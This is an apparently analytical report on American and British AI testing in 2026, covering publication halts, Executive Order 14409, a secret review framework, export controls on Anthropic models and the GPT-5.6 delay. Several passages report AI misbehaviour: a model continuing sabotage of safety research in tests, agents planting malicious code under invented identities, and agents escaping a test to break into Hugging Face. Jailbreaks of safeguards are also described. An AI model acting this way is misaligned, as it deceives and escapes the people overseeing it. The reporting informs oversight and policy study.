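In May 2026 the US institute signed testing agreements with three more leading AI companies. Within five weeks, Trump administration officials had told the institute to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The administration then drew up a framework for reviewing models before release and kept it secret. The public now learns less from American testing than it did in 2024, although more of the government probably knows about unreleased models.

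### The May agreements

On 5 May the institute, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. This gave the institute agreements with five companies, including the three that lead the field.

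NIST explained more about the tests than it had in 2024. It said developers often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, a point the 2024 joint reports had left vague. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force called TRAINS. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. If the findings of such a test are classified, the institute can't publish them, even after the model launches and the company has no objection.

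NIST said the purposes of the agreements were to share information, encourage voluntary improvements to products, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. It did not mention informing the public, although the institute's director, Chris Fall, described the work as "in the public interest". The renegotiated terms reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements' texts do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the new terms changed what the institute may publish.

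Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that on 11 May the link led to an error page, and later to the institute's general site. Staff were ordered to take the page down but not told why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The deletion kept very little from the public, because NIST had already emailed the news to subscribers and the press had covered it. But it suggests that someone with authority over the institute disliked either the agreements or the publicity.

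### How many evaluations the public has seen

In the May announcement, NIST said that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. By then it had published at least four full reports. Two were the joint reports of 2024. A letter by Republican senator Budd (2026) cites the other two, on Chinese models, in its footnotes.

| Published | Model | Developer | Country |
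|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | United States |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |

The table may be incomplete, so four is a minimum. It is also unclear whether NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations includes Chinese models, because NIST gave that figure while describing its agreements with developers, and DeepSeek is not among the companies it named. The table contains under 10% of the total if Chinese models are included, and under 5% if they are not, since only two of the four would then count.

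Some of the gap has an innocent explanation. The institute could hardly publish a report on a model whose existence was still a trade secret, and some of the 40 may have been brief checks that did not justify a report. But even if these reasons applied to half of the 40, four reports would cover at most a fifth of the rest.

The split by country matters more to anyone choosing a product. No full report on an American model appears to have come out since the one on o1 in December 2024. The DeepSeek reports compared Chinese models with American ones, so readers learned something about both. But a hospital choosing between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would find official warnings about a Chinese competitor and nothing similar about the products it was considering. It could easily conclude that the government had found nothing wrong with those products.

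Open-weight Chinese models come with no confidentiality agreement, so the institute may not have been protecting American companies on purpose. But in that case, what the public learns about a model depends on how the institute obtained it rather than on how dangerous it is.

### Executive Order 14409

The deletion in May came during a dispute over who should test AI models for the government. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April, had alarmed security officials. According to The Next Web, the Commerce Department wanted civilian testing to continue, national security officials wanted intelligence agencies to do it, and a third group of aides opposed any regulation that might slow American companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy in the White House, proposed a large testing center under the Director of National Intelligence.

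Commerce officials objected that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. That is a serious concern for a system that depends on voluntary cooperation. However, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) helped test o1 in 2024, and OpenAI kept cooperating afterward, so an intelligence agency's involvement doesn't necessarily drive companies away.

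On 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on testing at the last minute, saying he worried it could weaken America's lead in AI. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the final order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, where an earlier draft reportedly gave it 90. The shorter period was probably an improvement, as the commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* argues, because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

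Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Budd's letter describe how the review should work:

1. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of hacking ability.
2. They set a threshold, also classified, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models have crossed it.
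3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", selected organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The trusted partners get the model before the general public does.
5. The NSA director decides when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers.

Under the 2024 memoranda, the institute planned to give its findings to the company, but under the order even the company may need the NSA director's approval to see an assessment of its own model. This could undermine one of the best arguments for private testing, which is that developers can fix the flaws testers find. The NSA will presumably share serious flaws in most cases, since it has little to gain from leaving American companies exposed.

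The classified tests also cover only hacking, so the order doesn't give the government a new way to assess biological risks. The government still relies on the institute's voluntary agreements for that.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centers already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. Their review would allow some independent checking without revealing any test results, but it would add a step to a process that has at most 30 days. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order leaves undefined.

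Participation is voluntary on paper, since the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, quotes that clause but argues that the review is voluntary "in name only", mainly because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. A company that saw this happen to a competitor would hesitate to refuse access. The government may therefore have more power over companies in practice than the text of the order suggests, but the institute itself did not gain any of that power.

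### The halt to publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed the institute to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. It also reported that the institute would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the directive, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report. In a statement that did not explain the halt, a White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

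The reported reason was growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. This is a good reason to withhold some results. A detailed account of the attacks an unreleased model can carry out might encourage a foreign government to steal it, and a list of the tasks it failed could help a malware developer work around its limits. A short pause also made practical sense while a new group of agencies worked out what to classify.

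This reason does much less to justify a complete halt to publication, which also covers general verdicts on models already on sale. During the halt, the UK institute, which also works on national security risks, published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, so it evidently thought this wouldn't help attackers too much.

The timing is another problem. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the government had completed the framework required by the order by its deadline. If the pause was meant to last only until the new system was ready, August was a natural time to end it. But in November, ABC News was still reporting that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Officials could reply that finishing a framework is not the same as putting it into practice, but they do not appear to have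 given a date for publication to resume.

At least one result reached the public during the halt. The UK institute lists a report on the two institutes' joint July test of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, made by Moonshot AI. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quoted the report's finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". The American public learned of its own government's work through a foreign institute. Joint testing may offer a way around a halt in one country, but only if the other government remains willing to publish and keeps its access.

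### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties objected to the halt. On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He supported the NSA's involvement and the aim of protecting critical infrastructure, but asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

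This argument is hard for the administration to dismiss because it rests on the administration's own goal of competing with China. Secrecy about Chinese models does not protect any American company's secrets, and it leaves American businesses without a warning.

On 4 August five Democratic senators asked about the government's opaque standards for judging whether a model threatens national security (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Nine days later Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, complained in a letter to Lutnick that the institute had no permanent leader and had recently failed to publish findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

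Khanna's complaint was narrower than Budd's. Test results showing that a model repeats government propaganda are of little use to a hacker or a bomb-maker, so the security reasons reported in June don't explain why the institute would stop publishing them. A member of Congress can publicly ask for such information, but a letter doesn't oblige the administration to provide it.

### The unpublished framework

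The government's framework for reviewing models is dated 31 July 2026 and is seven pages long. Outsiders know this only from an index that government lawyers produced in a lawsuit. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

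The last of these questions affects Britain directly. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether it called for the UK institute's 17-day loss of access in September or officials decided on that separately, so they cannot judge whether it is likely to happen again.

In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Without the text, the public can't compare what companies asked for with what they got.

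Without public rules, favoritism is also hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, giving one party better AI before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened. But if it did, the Democrats might not find out, and they would have no published criteria to cite in a complaint. A company could be in the same position if officials delayed its model and let a competitor's through.

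A voluntary program needs less public law behind it than a compulsory one, and the government is entitled to keep some of its security planning secret. It could still publish how a review works without publishing the tests. An attacker would gain little from knowing how many days the government has, who makes the decision, how a company can challenge it, or what makes an organization a trusted partner.

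### The freedom of information suit

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that opposes what it considers abuses of executive power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments to enforce the request. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group agreed that frontier models need rigorous testing, but argued that the administration had set up the process without legal authority and with no oversight from Congress or outside experts.

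The government's first response, from the science office, was 132 pages long and almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that it revealed little except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

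In mid-September the group narrowed its request to four kinds of records: the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal basis for the program, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, the government said it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them.

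Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, draws on that letter and the accompanying Vaughn index. The index describes each withheld record and gives the government's reason for withholding it.

| Withheld record | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
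| Draft executive order, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

The government's case is strongest for the messages. It says the names of the trusted partners come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. An attacker with the names would also know which organizations held a powerful model before its release, and might find it easier to steal the model from a water company than from OpenAI.

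Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That may well be true of a passage that sets out how much hacking ability is too much, but it is less plausible for all seven pages, which presumably include routine details such as deadlines and contacts. A judge may be able to read the document in private and decide whether to release part of it, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's claims as of 6 November.

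The government identified only one document about the legal basis, the draft order, which includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government may have a sound legal argument, but nobody outside can examine it. The government listed no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The public could learn from the index alone that officials were telling companies which organizations could have early access to a covered model before they had finished writing the rules. The earliest message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework. Acting that early may have been reasonable in an emergency, but the final framework can't have guided those first decisions.

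The suit concerns only the rules for testing. If Protect Democracy won on every point, people would learn how the government reviews models and could check whether it followed its own procedures, but they would not learn how any model performed.

### Moving closer to the White House

The institute's position in the government also changed during the same months. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to manage the institute jointly with him. In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

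In November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that the White House might politicize decisions on risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

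There is a reasonable case for moving testing closer to the White House. Testing achieves little if the findings never reach the people in charge. The institute was also short of money and had no permanent leader, and other agencies were taking over its work. If a model turned out to be dangerous a week before launch, a White House official could probably reach the company's chief executive faster than a NIST scientist could.

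Britain also offers some support for this view. Burnham had the UK institute's November letter to him published, so a testing body can evidently work near the head of government and still speak in public.

But the American institute would report to Cairncross, who had reportedly helped order the halt to its publications. Nobody has shown that the White House has changed a finding. If it did, however, outsiders would have no published report to compare with the evidence, and a company would have no reason to reveal that officials had softened a result in its favor. The institute has no statutory basis, so its independence depends on how the officials above it behave.

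The promised influence is also uncertain. In June, Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were increasingly at odds over the administration's response to AI, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. An institute attached to one of these officials could lose influence when another official gained it. Congress would ordinarily have to approve more money, and its members were already asking what had happened to the institute's reports.

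### The White House Accord

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they kept their promises, ABC News reported.

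The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with the institute in May, is not among the six.

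Outside auditors could help explain why a company released a model, which government testing can't do. An audit of internal controls might check whether staff followed the company's safety rules, or whether managers overruled a warning before a launch.

The value of the audits will depend on what they cover and how independent the auditors are, neither of which the deadlines determine. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so in early contracts the companies and auditors may decide for themselves what to examine. The companies also choose the auditors and presumably pay them, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient.

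None of the announced deadlines requires anyone to publish an audit result. A company could hire an auditor in December, learn from the auditor's report in the spring that its controls had failed, and keep the report private without missing a deadline.

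## Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6: who acted on the test results

In June 2026, while the US institute was under orders not to publish, the US government intervened in two companies' releases. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for almost three weeks, and the White House got OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. The UK institute had tested Anthropic's models before launch, and the US institute apparently had too. But a report from Amazon prompted the export controls, and the US institute's tests seem to have had little influence on them.

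### April to July 2026

| Date | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organizations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Export controls bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone | Commerce Department, then Anthropic |
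| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some US organizations | US government |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| 30 June | Export controls end, and Fable 5 returns the next day | Commerce Department |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | OpenAI, after more government testing |

Anthropic imposed the April restriction itself, because Mythos Preview was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and by June it thought they were.

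Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. When Fable 5's filters, called classifiers, detect certain requests, such as those about hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks some of these restrictions, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK institute (AISI) published its first results on Mythos Preview in April. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

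The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered. Its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute also advised organizations to install security updates regularly and keep thorough logs, which a hospital could do without waiting for any government to act.

In May the institute reported on a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this version as the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. If so, the institute's first post understated what the partners' model could do, and readers waited about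 five weeks for a more accurate figure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) published the institute's findings on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, quoting the institute's own summaries with their caveats. The institute found Mythos 5 about as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview. Neither could finish a new simulation with some basic defenses, although Mythos 5 got as far as step 21 of 23.

The tests of Fable 5's safeguards were less reassuring. Within a few hours, the institute's staff had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. The institute called these interim results from a "compressed testing window" and warned against using the time taken to compare Fable 5 with other models.

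The institute was still testing the safeguards when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic (2026) says outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, but it did not have to wait for the institute to finish.

The institute also tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research. The model never did so unprompted. When testers had it continue from a record in which it had apparently already begun the sabotage, it actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two Opus models. The institute was unsure what this meant for real use but thought the increase noteworthy.

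In July, Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took during the institute's hacking tests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to get it approved. A person rejected the code. The institute had switched off the company's hacking safeguards for these tests, so they do not show how the model behaves in ordinary use. The June ban was about what people might get the model to do, which is a different danger.

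### American results in the system cards

Transformer reports that Anthropic's card for these models and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 each list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. Anthropic's table of contents is consistent with this, with four headings that name the UK institute and none that name the US institute. The four sections cover hacking ability, safeguards, alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. "Multiple vulnerabilities" slightly overstates the UK findings, since most concern the model's abilities and behavior. The safeguards section describes one jailbreak that the institute gradually extended.

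Despite the lack of American findings, the US government helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The statement does not name the agency involved. The system card also mentions an unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks and could not get Fable 5 to comply with any harmful hacking request. That partner could be a company or a government body.

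| What the institutes tested | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Published hacking results in April and May | No published results |
| Mythos 5 | Tested hacking and alignment before launch, with summaries in the system card | Seems to have tested the model days before the ban, according to Transformer |
| Fable 5's safeguards | Started before launch and continued afterward, with interim findings in the system card | Tested the original and improved versions by 30 June, according to Anthropic |
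| GPT-5.6 | Found vulnerabilities that OpenAI's card lists, according to Transformer | Tested it before the general release, with no published results |

The only American verdict on Fable 5 to become public came from Anthropic, which wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the US institute's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This probably reflects their view, since Anthropic would have been foolish to misquote a government body while negotiating with the government. But readers got no scores, methods or testing time, and the institute could not supply them because of the halt to publication. The UK findings at least showed what the testers had achieved and roughly how long it took.

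### The export controls

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order under its export control powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios. The license requirement covered "deemed" exports, meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country, according to the later letter that ended it, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government therefore used trade law to do what no AI safety law allowed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company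 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls.

Anthropic says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its concerns to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, whose department does not test AI models.

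*Suspending Fable 5 access* relays an administration official's account to Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken the model had raised national security fears, and that officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If so, the government had doubts before the launch and turned to export controls after failing to persuade Anthropic. Anthropic didn't mention any request to pause in its statements of 12 and 30 June.

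Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

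Anthropic's 12 June statement was selective. The company correctly said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it left out the UK institute's progress toward one, which Anthropic had disclosed three days earlier. It also described the jailbreaks disclosed to it as benign or minor. That seems generous for a jailbreak that sometimes produced several steps of an attack, although the UK institute did not say whether weaker models could have done the same.

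The government's decision to leave details of the jailbreak out of its letter to Anthropic is hard to defend. It made sense to keep them from the public, but if the jailbreak was dangerous, Anthropic needed them to fix it.

### What outsiders could work out

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published its review of Mythos on 11 June, the day before the ban. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI used results from the UK institute's hacking tasks and simulated attacks, reading some scores off published charts. The review lists no data from the US institute.

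The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws. The review was less certain that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

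Epoch AI's findings help in judging the ban, although Epoch was not writing about it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique mainly got Fable 5 to find flaws, where the evidence for a leap was weakest. The exception was code that exploited a flaw, but Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A careful outsider could therefore find Anthropic's defense plausible.

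Amazon's report does not appear to be public, so independent researchers could not repeat the comparison to confirm the claim. The US institute could have said whether weaker models did as well, but it was not publishing its findings. Officials may also have had intelligence about attackers that they could not reveal.

The public had more information about the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic's card describes a public competition that drew about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. It produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one, though contestants could not use highly automated attacks. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, exploited a flaw in Firefox after spending five days adapting an earlier attack to the launch safeguards. Readers of the card would have expected someone to find a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 fairly soon, but they could not learn why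 the one that was found justified withdrawing the model from everyone.

### The reversal

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government first let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models.

The new classifier is one explanation for the reversal, but there was also political pressure. Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The US institute's favorable view of the safeguards may have helped too. Without a published decision, outsiders can't tell whether officials thought that Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or that the problem was minor after all.

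Anthropic has since proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A published score would have given the public a basis for debate in June.

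Anthropic also promised to give the government computing power, earlier access to its most advanced models and staff to work alongside the testers, and to warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks. None of these commitments involves publishing the government's findings.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The government did not issue a legal order. A source said the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

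OpenAI agreed to a limited launch on 26 June. According to Fortune (2026), it said publicly that it was acting at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman went further with staff, telling them that the government was approving access customer by customer. He also said this was not how OpenAI wanted to release models in the long term.

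The US institute then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the model's release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

That accurately describes the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing, but is less convincing as an account of what happened. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said officials had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. The earliest of the withheld government messages naming trusted partners is dated 25 June, the day before the limited launch, but the public does not know which company received it.

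The institute's tests may have had more influence in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's, because they came before the general release. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He may have been right, but he also had a good reason to be polite. The public did not learn what most of the changes were or whether a test result had prompted any of them.

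Transformer nevertheless describes the institute as only peripherally involved in delaying and approving GPT-5.6. Both this and Axios' account could be true if the institute ran the tests while other officials decided whether to ask for a delay and when to end it. If the White House's denial is accurate and nobody in government made a decision, a customer or member of Congress who thinks the model came out too late or too early has no official decision to challenge.

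### Results and authority in the same department

The US institute and the bureau that issued the export controls both belong to the Commerce Department, so the institute could share its test results without going outside the department. But no known rule required the bureau to ask for the results or to explain a decision that went against them.

The institute was also in a weak position to insist. CNN's Hadas Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that after the White House had the May announcement deleted, the institute was told to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies. Those limits cannot have been absolute, because its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials in June. But Transformer cites a Politico report naming seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos,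 and Fall, whose meetings came the following Monday, was not one of them.

There are good reasons to separate testing from decisions. Scientists who don't have to decide on a ban have less reason to skew their results, and politicians should be accountable for withdrawing a product that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people. But the separation helps the public only if the person deciding has to consider the test results and give reasons, because otherwise a government can have good evidence and base its decision on something else.

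The UK institute had published far more evidence, but it had no authority over an American company. Its jailbreak of Fable 5 was public from 9 June, but no American official appears to have cited it as a reason for the ban. Amazon's report led to a ban three days after the launch, although Anthropic says the report showed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. Amazon had taken its concerns to a cabinet secretary, which seems to have had more influence than either institute's testing.

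## Giving testers legal powers: the British debate and the laws of California and the EU

Legislation could give a testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute the authority it lacks. A law could require companies to hand over their models, let officials delay or withdraw a model, or require somebody to publish the test results. Few laws do all three. California makes companies publish a good deal but gives its officials no right to test models, while the European Union gives its officials that right but requires much less publication. In the autumn of 2026, Britain began seeking its own powers through a cybersecurity bill.

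### Britain's move away from a purely voluntary system

In the spring of 2026, British ministers still described voluntary testing mainly as a success. On 20 May a minister was asked in the Commons whether the government would change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The minister promised only to keep the matter under review, and said the institute was "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged with" is a loose phrase, since Google had engaged with the institute for years and still handed over Gemini 2.5 Pro late. That summer Kanishka Narayan, who became AI minister under Burnham, defended the voluntary system before a Commons committee but did not rule out a law.

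Pressure for a law increased after July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what rules required companies to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering statutory requirements.

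Onwurah also raised a concern about Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest, though she did not accuse him of leaking anything. The case also matters for testing, because an arrangement that depends on goodwill between officials and companies is harder to trust when people move between government and industry.

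On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), discusses pre-market testing by regulators as one of the problems with existing protections. It focuses mostly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, which the institute leaves to other parts of government. A regulator of this kind would therefore have a much wider job than checking whether an AI model can help with a cyber-attack.

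### The measures of 12 October

The White House's request to withhold models from the UK institute also came in September. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks took place at a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. With a legal right to test the models, the government would have needed less of this diplomacy, though probably still some.

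Narayan also confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Naming a model during testing did no obvious harm, which weakens the case for his earlier refusal to discuss access to Grok.

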